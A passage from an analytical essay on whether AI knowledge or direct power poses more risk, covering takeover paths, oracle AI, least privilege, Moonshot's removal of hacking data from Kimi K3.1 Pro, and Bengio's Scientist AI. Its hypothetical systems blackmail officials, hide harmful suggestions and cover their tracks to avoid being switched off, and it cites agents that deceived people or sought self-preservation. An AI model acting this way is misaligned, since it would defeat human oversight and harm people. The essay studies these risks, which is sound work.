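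Several readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast site give a better reply, which is that people differ too little from one another to show what a much larger difference would do. A simple model makes the point. Suppose that a person's power is the sum of their skill and of an independent amount of authority. The correlation between skill and power is then

$$r=\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_A^2}},$$

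where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_A$ measure how much skill and authority vary. If authority varies three times as much as skill, the correlation is only 0.32. Now add minds whose skills vary ten times as much, and leave everything else unchanged. The correlation rises to 0.96. A weak correlation among people is therefore no evidence that skill would stay unimportant over a much wider range. But the model lets skill replace authority without limit, and Patel could fairly refuse to grant that. However skilled a forger is, the bank may still telephone the account's owner.

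Other readers say that an AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share memories, and that it could talk to every voter individually. But it could talk to people without gaining their trust, and the persuasion experiments give mixed evidence about how far an AI could get them to act. The reading system could still earn some trust by often being right, like the bank's oracle.

Patel does expect AI to gain power, but through automated firms outcompeting everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way rather than a single AI outthinking the world. This would also turn knowledge into power, though more slowly and publicly than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A firm that uses what it knows to sell better products gains money, then land and machines, and its customers consent to every sale. This might be harder to stop than a plot, because there may never be an obvious reason to intervene.

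### Breaking in and being let in

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. It is now hard to argue that a skilled AI could not gain power by digital means. The test is much weaker evidence about whether anyone would stop such an AI in time, because no one was actively defending the network.

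An AI may not have to break in to gain power. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026), OpenAI has opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects, so a user can give a Dot direct power in a few minutes.

Each agent has little power on its own. If a million people each connected an account with $1,000 in it, the agents could spend a billion dollars in total, even though nobody had decided to give an AI control of that much money and each user would see only one agent and one account. The agents would amount to one powerful system only if they acted together, and a bank or OpenAI itself would probably notice a million strange payments.

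Companies have similar reasons to hand over power. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reports that they want "AI employees" who can independently fill any role a human employee can. Carlsmith explains the pressure with a story about chimpanzees that scientists have bred to be smarter than people. In their laboratory, the chimps will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Even people who know that the chimps might seize power if they could will find it hard not to use them during a pandemic, or when a rival already does.

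Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people will always be drawn to letting AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the risk of damaging errors to hold people back. They concede that if a person has to approve every action, either that person tends to approve without checking properly or the company loses to a less careful competitor, so they prefer audits and automatic limits.

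Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason for calm is that adoption is slow. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to rearrange buildings and jobs around it. By contrast, OpenAI took about three months to extend Dots from its more expensive subscriptions to the $20 one. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that offering people software doesn't mean they use it for anything important. That answer is reasonable so far, but it will be weaker if people start connecting their work accounts to Dots.

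### Robots and the people who repair them

Money and computer access have no physical effect by themselves. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, argues that economic growth depends on building real objects, and that a lack of intelligence isn't what limits it. He heard an AI engineer suggest that future systems would bring clean water to struggling cities, and replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. In his account, the obstacles are residents who don't want to pay more, water workers who fear for their jobs, shopkeepers who don't want the street dug up, a finance minister with other priorities and, in some cities, armed gangs that resell the water. An AI could understand all of these, he says, and still have no way to overcome them.

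The reading system might find a bargain nobody had thought of, because it would know what each of these people would settle for. It would still have no money to pay the workers, and the gangs would still have guns. But Fukuyama's example is a project that many people can block, and shutting down a water system requires the help of far fewer people than building one.

Robots would reduce the need for people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could still run its power plants, mine its materials and make its own chips if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it is more likely than not that AI will reach that point within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen.

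Humanoid robots exist in 2026, but they don't yet do much useful work. Cotra believes manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of them. They can walk and dance, which is mostly a matter of physics, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Lee doubts that their hands, batteries and joints are anywhere near good enough. Cotra suspects the bodies are better than the software controlling them, as was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, a more skilled AI could put existing robots to use. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with her and cite recent progress from training robots in simulation. Fukuyama says that no amount of superintelligence could simulate real materials well enough. That may be true for designing a new product, but simulation is evidently good enough to teach a robot to move.

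Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. So Cotra's forecast is at least arithmetically possible if an AI economy needs millions of robots rather than hundreds of millions. Lee's main objection is about repairs. If each robot worked for only a week and nobody repaired it, fewer than 100,000 of the 5 million robots made in the tenth year would be working at any one time.

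He also thinks the last part of each job will be the hardest to automate. Even if a robot does 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the rest. Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, has made the same point about repairing overhead power lines and replacing failed servers, which few if any robots can do.

An AI wouldn't have to replace everyone to become dangerous. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need the labour of tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track that number. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced people might be enough. Both she and Lee think an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces well before robots could replace them, though Lee hopes nobody would put up with it. An AI that didn't intend to outlast people could do terrible damage while it still depended on them.

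### How a powerful system could learn

The factory system has the opposite problem. It could use a production line to make cameras and send drones to look inside every warehouse in the country. It could also experiment, as with the dam's sticking lever, without needing anyone's permission.

Power lets a system run many experiments at once but doesn't make any of them shorter. A farmer with one field would need 1,024 seasons to compare 1,024 fertilisers. A system with 1,024 fields could compare them all in one season, but it would still have to wait until the harvest for the results.

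According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction and control overlap, because accurate predictions sometimes require acting on the world first. The reviewer replies that a weather model able to run experiments would make better forecasts but still couldn't control the weather. Both points seem right. A system can learn by acting, but knowing more doesn't let it take an action that is unavailable to it, as in the gas leak example.

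The factory system must also detect that it is missing information. If it treats its delayed stock count as current, it has no reason to build a better one. Its owners might build one for it, since they want it to work well.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against planned economies and gave a general reason to doubt that a central authority could learn enough, however powerful it was. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises his argument, no single mind ever has all the knowledge needed to allocate a society's resources sensibly. The knowledge is scattered among millions of people, depends on their particular circumstances, and often changes too quickly for anyone to gather and use. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of choosing how much fire insurance to buy, which depends partly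 on how a particular house is built.

Hayek thought that prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, and cafés buy less coffee without hearing about the frost. A system that took over an economy could lose this source of information. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) traces the debate Hayek joined to the claim that common ownership of factories and materials would abolish the market prices planners need to compare plans. If the factory system seized every factory, no seller would be left to raise a price, so the system would lose knowledge as it gained power.

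Better sensors could make up for some of this, particularly where facts are merely scattered or change quickly. Suppose that each fact about the country changes at random, once every ten days on average, and that the system checks every fact once in $T$ days. On average, the share of its records that are still current is

$$\frac{1-e^{-T/10}}{T/10}.$$

Checking every day keeps 95 per cent of the records current, checking every ten days keeps 63 per cent current, and checking every hundred days keeps 10 per cent current. A system that can build ten times as many cameras can check ten times as often, so it can largely solve this part of Hayek's problem.

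Cameras help less with what people know but have never put into words. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects AI to acquire such knowledge by training on these jobs, which would be profitable, or by reading the textbooks and learning the rest by trial and error, working badly at first. The second method suits a system that already controls the machines.

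Some of this knowledge may be easier to collect than Hayek supposed. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to share unwritten know-how within organisations, cites research suggesting that most of it stays unshared because people are too busy to explain it or never have the right conversation. A patient AI could learn a great deal by asking them. But people also deliberately hide knowledge from their colleagues, and hostility and abuse are among the causes listed in the research. The studies are about offices, not coercion by an AI, but they suggest that frightening people is a poor way to find out what they know. A frightened engineer, for example, may answer every question and still leave out a crucial detail.

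Other knowledge may belong to a group rather than to any one person. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes recent work by Collins and Thorne, who argue that scientists' judgments about which papers to take seriously rest on conversations within small, closed groups of experts, which language models can't currently access. The paper also cites Budding, who argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in one philosophical sense of the term. A powerful system could record these conversations, but it is still in dispute whether it would then understand what the experts understand or would have to become a member of the group first.

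Recent economic research doesn't settle whether AI overcomes Hayek's objection. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* uses a simulation to compare one central planner with arrangements that have several centres. The planner can't see true demand but receives a noisy signal of it and a correction based on local information. The simulation leaves out what Hayek considered the hard part, because in a real economy nobody starts with the table of data, and people's wants and methods change while the planner is working. By the paper's own account, the simulated arrangements don't yet all face the same problem of discovery. The paper also cites Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, who treat the market as one algorithm among others, good at processing some kinds of knowledge under some institutions. If that is right, an AI planner might do better than a market in steel but worse in restaurants.

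Even if Hayek's argument is entirely right, it is about running an economy well, so it offers less reassurance about a system whose only goal is to dominate one. The Soviet Union planned its economy for decades without solving Hayek's problem, and it still built thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Which conversion is faster and easier to notice

In both directions some steps take minutes and others take years.

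| | Knowledge into power | Power into knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | A user connects an account, or the system breaks into a network | A drone looks inside a warehouse |
| Weeks or months | The system recruits helpers or earns money | A factory makes cameras, and field trials finish |
| Years | Robots replace the people who do repairs | The system learns what experts have never written down |
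| What people might notice | A strange request, a payment, later a new building | Drones and cameras, from the first day |

The reading system can prepare in secret, because reading leaves hardly any trace outside its own computers. It becomes visible when it first approaches someone, and anyone it approaches may report it, but by then it may have spent months choosing whom to ask. If its owners are giving it more accounts and permissions anyway, it has even less to hide, because its power grows openly and nobody considers that an attack.

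The factory system can't easily hide what it is doing, but it has less need to. People who see drones over every street can tell that it is learning about them, but they still have to stop a system that already commands the drones. If people catch the reading system early, they can switch it off before it controls anything. In the formula for repeated attempts, the reading system's risk $d$ is highest at the beginning and falls as it gains power. The factory system's risk may be low from the start, unless its owners have kept some way to switch it off that it doesn't know about.

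## How goals and restrictions change the comparison

The examples so far have given the two systems different goals. The factory system has mostly done harm by mistake, while the reading system has blackmailed a minister and tried to get a dam opened. Anyone who finds the reading system more frightening may be reacting to its goals rather than its knowledge. To compare the systems fairly, we have to give both the same goal, then change that goal and see whether the ranking changes.

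### Four kinds of goal

Suppose a government asks each system to increase the country's wheat harvest. The best place for new fields is a marsh, which also supplies a village with drinking water.

A system with a well-meant goal shares the government's aims, including those nobody thought to mention. The factory system still drains the marsh, because its cameras don't show where the village gets its water. The reading system has read the village's letters to the water board, so it recommends land somewhere else.

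An indifferent system's goal is the wheat, and it gives no weight to whether the villagers live or die. The factory system drains the marsh, and even with better cameras it wouldn't look for the village's pipes. The reading system knows about the pipes but leaves them out of its recommendation, because the minister might reject it if he heard about them.

A hostile system's goal is to harm the villagers. The factory system can do this, but it doesn't know which marsh matters to them and may have to drain every marsh in the district. The reading system knows which valve to close, but it has to get an engineer to close it without realising what will happen.

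In the last case the goal comes from a malicious user. A landowner wants his neighbours to leave so that he can buy their fields cheaply. If he controls the factory system, he can tell it where the village gets its water, and its ignorance no longer protects the villagers. If he has the reading system, he can ask which night the pumping station is unguarded and go there himself with a spanner. The reading system normally needs to find somebody willing to help it, but here the person reading its answers already wants to do harm. A malicious user can therefore supply some of the power or knowledge that either system lacks, but only as much as he has himself. The landowner can wreck only one pump, and he may know nothing about villages in the next valley.

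### Knowing what people want and not caring

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, argues that knowledge doesn't guarantee good goals. He rejects the idea that an AI that doesn't understand the instruction "be friendly" is too stupid to hurt us, while an AI that does understand it will be friendly as soon as somebody gives the instruction.

Bensinger replies that an AI could understand the instruction perfectly and not care. An AI clever enough to work out what people value can predict what they will object to without adopting their values as its goal. A con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than the victim's family does. So more knowledge can correct a mistake but can't fix a bad goal, as with the program that deleted patients from a hospital's waiting list.

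The idea also wrongly assumes that a system too ignorant to understand people is too weak to hurt them. The factory system doesn't understand people but can still hurt them.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a purer example, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that resets time until events match the future its user has described. It has enormous power but no understanding of the user. It has a button for users who regret their wish, and its makers have set it to avoid any future in which somebody presses that button. A user who starts to reach for the button is killed by a burning beam, because that is one way to keep it from being pressed. A well-meaning system that learned what the button was for would stop dropping beams, but an indifferent one might find less noticeable ways to keep people away from the button.

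Richard Loosemore objects to stories of this kind in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In one of his examples, a "nanny" AI tries to make people happy by forcing everyone to have their brain connected to a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks that an AI able to do this would understand concepts well enough to see that its programmed goal might not match what people meant. If it couldn't see that, he wouldn't call it superintelligent. Bensinger answers that the AI would have no reason to correct the mismatch even if it saw it, because the programmed goal is by assumption what motivates it.

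They seem to be partly discussing different systems. If the nanny is trying to do what people meant, the drip is a mistake, and Loosemore is right that a much more knowledgeable nanny wouldn't make it. If it is trying to maximise a number that its programmers called happiness, more knowledge only helps it find a more effective drip.

Bensinger was writing about an AI with a programmed goal, but nobody programs a language model's goals line by line. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that today's models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. That may make it easier for later training to turn those concepts into goals. Current models also usually do what their users intend, rather than just understanding it. But the essay acknowledges that a system can know what honesty means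 without being motivated by it. Good behaviour is also limited evidence of good goals, for the reason Carlsmith gives about systems that pass tests.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how goals combine with power and knowledge. Expected harm is

$$H = n\,q\,h\,u,$$

where $n$ is the number of acts, $q$ is the share of them that do harm, $h$ is the size of each harm, and $u$ is the share of the damage that nobody undoes. All the numbers that follow are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

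Suppose that a well-meaning but ignorant factory system carries out 1,000 acts and 1 per cent of them do harm. If each harm has size 10 and people can undo half the damage, the expected harm is

$$1{,}000\times0.01\times10\times0.5=50.$$

Now suppose that a hostile reading system makes 1,000 harmful suggestions and people follow 2 per cent of them. With the same size of harm and the same chance of repair, the result is

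$$1{,}000\times0.02\times10\times0.5=100.$$

If people follow only 0.5 per cent of the suggestions, the harm falls to 25. The two systems do equal harm at 1 per cent, where people follow hostile suggestions as often as the other system's well-meant acts go wrong. If the other quantities are equal, the system with the higher rate does more harm. Nobody knows how often people would follow a real hostile adviser, because the persuasion experiments asked people for opinions and small donations.

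This calculation still compares a well-meaning system with a hostile one. The table gives invented figures for all four goals, again assuming 1,000 acts or suggestions, harms of size 10 and half the damage undone.

| Goal | Factory system: acts that do harm | Harm | Reading system: suggestions that are harmful and followed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well meant | 1% | 50 | 0.05% | 2.5 |
| Indifferent | 5% | 250 | 2.5% | 125 |
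| Hostile | 50% | 2,500 | 2% | 100 |
| From a malicious user | 80% | 4,000 | 10% | 500 |

In the first two rows, people follow half of the reading system's suggestions. When its goals are good, only one suggestion in 1,000 is harmful, because the system is well informed. The hostile factory system misses half its targets because it can't see them properly. A malicious user helps the factory system aim, but can carry out only a tenth of the reading system's suggestions alone.

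With these figures, the factory system does more harm in every row. But a well-meaning factory system does less harm than a reading system with any of the other goals, so a difference in goals can outweigh a difference in direct power.

The indifferent reading system does slightly more harm than the hostile one because its plans increase the harvest and people are glad to follow them. A hostile system could also hide its harmful suggestions among useful ones, so its figure of 100 is probably too low compared with the indifferent system's 125.

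The weakest assumption is that every harm is the same size. An informed hostile system can choose its targets. If each of the 20 harmful suggestions that people followed did 250 units of harm instead of 10, the total would be 2,500, the same as for the hostile factory system. Bursting a dam above a city could easily be more than 25 times as bad as demolishing a warehouse. So when both systems are hostile, the ranking depends on whether choosing targets well increases the harm per act by a larger factor than needing helpers reduces the number of acts.

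The model also treats the number of acts as fixed, although people would stop using a system once they had traced some harm to it. Suppose that they stop after the first harmful act they trace. The well-meaning factory system doesn't hide its mistakes, so they trace half of them. The hostile reading system covers its tracks, and they trace only one in 20 of its harmful acts. If a system's acts are harmful with probability $q$ and people trace each harmful act with probability $t$, the expected number of harmful acts is

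$$\frac{1-(1-qt)^n}{t}.$$

The factory system then does about 10 units of harm before people stop it. The reading system does about 63 if people follow 2 per cent of its suggestions, and about 22 if they follow 0.5 per cent. In the simpler model, where people could not respond, the reading system did less harm than the factory system at 0.5 per cent. It does more here because it can hide what it has done.

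### When better information makes things worse

Better cameras would make the factory system less ignorant, but whether they reduce harm depends on its goals. If the system means well and the cameras cut the share of its acts that go wrong from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected harm falls from 50 to 5. If it is hostile, the cameras help it find its targets, and hitting 90 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent raises the harm from 2,500 to 4,500.

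Its owners may not know which kind of system they have. Let $p$ be the probability that it is hostile. The cameras save 45 units if it is well-meaning and cost 2,000 if it isn't, so they reduce expected harm only if

$$45(1-p) > 2{,}000\,p,$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 2.2 per cent.

The exact threshold comes from invented numbers, but there is a general reason for it to be low. A powerful hostile system does so much harm that making it moderately more accurate can outweigh the benefit of preventing nearly all honest mistakes. The owners of a powerful system therefore need to be fairly sure of its goals before they give it the knowledge it lacks.

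### What it means to call an oracle safer

Armstrong and colleagues conclude in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that oracles are not particularly safe, but are still strictly safer than AI without their restrictions.

That comparison is between two systems with the same knowledge, only one of which can act directly. It doesn't rank the reading system against the factory system, because the factory system has more direct power and less knowledge. Even if limiting either power or knowledge makes a system safer, that doesn't show which limit reduces the risk more.

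In the invented figures, a hostile system with both direct power and knowledge does 4,500 units of harm. Removing only its direct power reduces the harm to 100 units, and removing only its knowledge reduces it to 2,500. Both restrictions help, but different numbers could make removing knowledge the more effective one.

Restricting a system's direct power reduces harm whether its goals are good or bad, but restricting its knowledge reduces harm only when its goals are bad. A well-meaning system with both power and knowledge does 5 units of harm. Without direct power it does 2.5, but without knowledge it does 50. This is a reason to restrict power first when a system's goals are uncertain, although the comparison leaves out the good that a well-meaning system could have done.

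### Restricting permissions

Least privilege, which means granting a system only the access its task requires, restricts its direct power. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends it for AI agents, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The main benefit of restricting a system's permissions is that people can do it without knowing anything about the system's goals. A program that plans wheat fields doesn't need to control sluices, and without that control it can't drain a marsh by mistake, on purpose or for a landowner. An owner can also print a list of a system's permissions, which makes them much easier to inspect than its goals.

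Restrictions also prevent useful work. Suppose that each of the factory system's 990 harmless acts does 1 unit of good. If its owners take away half its permissions at random, they prevent 25 units of harm and lose 495 units of good. Least privilege is supposed to reduce that loss by removing only the permissions that the task doesn't need. This works well for a payroll program, which does the same thing every month. It is harder for an agent that has to find out why a website is slow, because nobody knows in advance which of the company's computers it will need to check. People then tend to grant too much access, or to approve requests one at a time and lose some of the speed they wanted the agent for.

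Restricting permissions also does little to limit the reading system, which has very few to begin with. Its influence comes from readers of its output who have permissions of their own.

The person who runs a system also decides what it may do, so least privilege doesn't help when that person is malicious. A company that offers its model over the internet can still refuse to serve them, but anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them on their own computers. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that once the files are widely available, the developer has less ability to restrict access or update safeguards.

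### Restricting knowledge

A developer can still decide what an open-weight model learns before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training.

As Moonshot increased that training, the model became steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material scattered through its general training data and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

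Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. To measure the effect, it tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and succeeded if it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for four models.

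| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but this reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

A persistent user could make up some of the difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would succeed in a little over 40 per cent of attempts. Five attempts would then give it a success rate of about 94 per cent, higher than the other version achieved with three. In practice, the model's failures are probably concentrated on the harder tasks, so extra attempts would help less than this estimate suggests.

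The small effect makes sense if breaking into software is mostly a skill. A model that understands how programs use memory can work out much of what a hacking manual contains, and a model with internet access can look up the manual. Facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as a particular person's password, should be much easier to withhold.

Still, missing knowledge has an advantage over a model's refusals, because nobody can talk a model into using a skill it doesn't have. NIST found that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations when testers asked. Every copy of a model also has the same gap in knowledge, at least until somebody trains it further, which matters because a release is permanent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's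 warning that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Removing the data also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that hardly anyone checks. But engineers have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it, so a model that is worse at finding vulnerabilities is also less useful for defence. It may also leave more vulnerabilities in the code it writes. In terms of the harm model, removing the data reduces what a malicious user can do but may increase honest mistakes.

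The released model seems to have kept most of its general ability. It scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

One developer's restraint also achieves little if a rival's model has the same skill. By Moonshot's own figures, a criminal could download DeepSeek's model and do slightly better than with the restricted Kimi. But Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of AI hacking ability. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, so by that standard the release may have succeeded, even though 81 per cent is a high score for a model that anyone can run.

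### Knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI systems that have knowledge but no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues criticize the leading AI companies for concentrating on agents that can plan and act on their own across almost every kind of task. They cite experiments in which such agents deceived people or tried to preserve themselves, although nobody had given them those goals. Their alternative is a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world.

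A Scientist AI resembles the reading system in that both are well informed and neither controls any machines, but the reading system may have goals. If it is hostile, only its weakness protects people, and it may find a way to turn its knowledge into power. A Scientist AI would have no goals and therefore no use for power. If the proposal works, the hostile and indifferent rows of the table would not apply to a Scientist AI, and it would be just as knowledgeable.

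Bengio and his colleagues expect such a system to speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety. They also suggest using it as a guardrail against agents other people may build anyway.

The malicious user remains a problem, because he brings his own goal and needs only accurate answers. An oracle with no goals can also do harm by accident, as when its forecast of a bank failure starts a run. It also may not stay passive for long, since a programmer could connect it to a mailbox, repeatedly ask which message would be most likely to achieve some aim, and send whatever it suggests. The combined system would then act much like an agent, even though the oracle itself has no goals.

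Restricting a system to giving explanations also means losing the work an agent would have done. A company that wants somebody to run its warehouse gets little from a machine that only explains warehouses, so it may buy an agent from another developer. Bengio and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should accept that kind of loss when the possible harm is catastrophic. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks ordinary agents are to turn out hostile or indifferent, and on whether a system can become very knowledgeable without having goals. The second point is in doubt because a good scientist chooses which experiment to do next, and that choice is already a kind of action.

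### Relying on neither ignorance nor weakness

Least privilege makes safety depend partly on a system's weakness, and removing training data makes it depend partly on the system's ignorance. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test is stricter, requiring that an AI do no harm even if it had unlimited power and knowledge. If an AI would fail the test, he argues on LessWrong, its programmers have written something that in a sense wants to hurt them and is held back only by what it can't do or doesn't know, and they should have written a different program.

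Yudkowsky compares this to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the next such alignment were a century away, NASA's engineers would conclude that the code was handling some general case wrongly and fix it. Similarly, Yudkowsky would like an AI to stop and ask whenever it finds that it has new abilities, however unlikely a sudden gain may be. He would also like it to choose only among kinds of plan that people have already approved, so that new options don't lead to strange new actions.

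Yudkowsky thinks people should design an AI as if every restriction on it will fail. He still wants restrictions as a second line of defence, planned as if the design has failed.

A commenter named Paul doubts that the test needs to cover every extreme. If one part of an AI, or one AI among many, became omniscient while the others did not, he says safety would be nice to have but ambitious to ask for. He doesn't expect huge differences in power to arise unnoticed in normal operation, because the AI systems that design new ones would see them. He also thinks people can say fairly precisely how small a difference must be to be safe.

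Yudkowsky replies that a system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or shut down safely. He asks what would keep the system safe otherwise. Another commenter points out that Paul had called the situation unlikely rather than safe.

Paul was discussing differences between AIs, but his objection also applies to the factory system and the reading system, which are extreme cases that nobody may ever build. But large imbalances already arise unnoticed on a small scale, as when the access token at PocketOS gave an agent power without knowledge of the consequences. Paul could fairly answer that this was one careless company and that the designers of much more capable systems would watch for such imbalances. His argument is stronger for differences that develop slowly inside a carefully run project than for permissions that somebody left on a disk.

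The test can also miss failures caused by ignorance, because it grants knowledge and power together. A well-meaning factory system could pass it. With every fact available, the system would know about the people asleep in the warehouse and leave the building standing. The real system doesn't have those facts, and it knocks the building down. To catch that kind of failure, the designers would have to run the test again with the power but not the knowledge, and check whether the system would know enough to wait.
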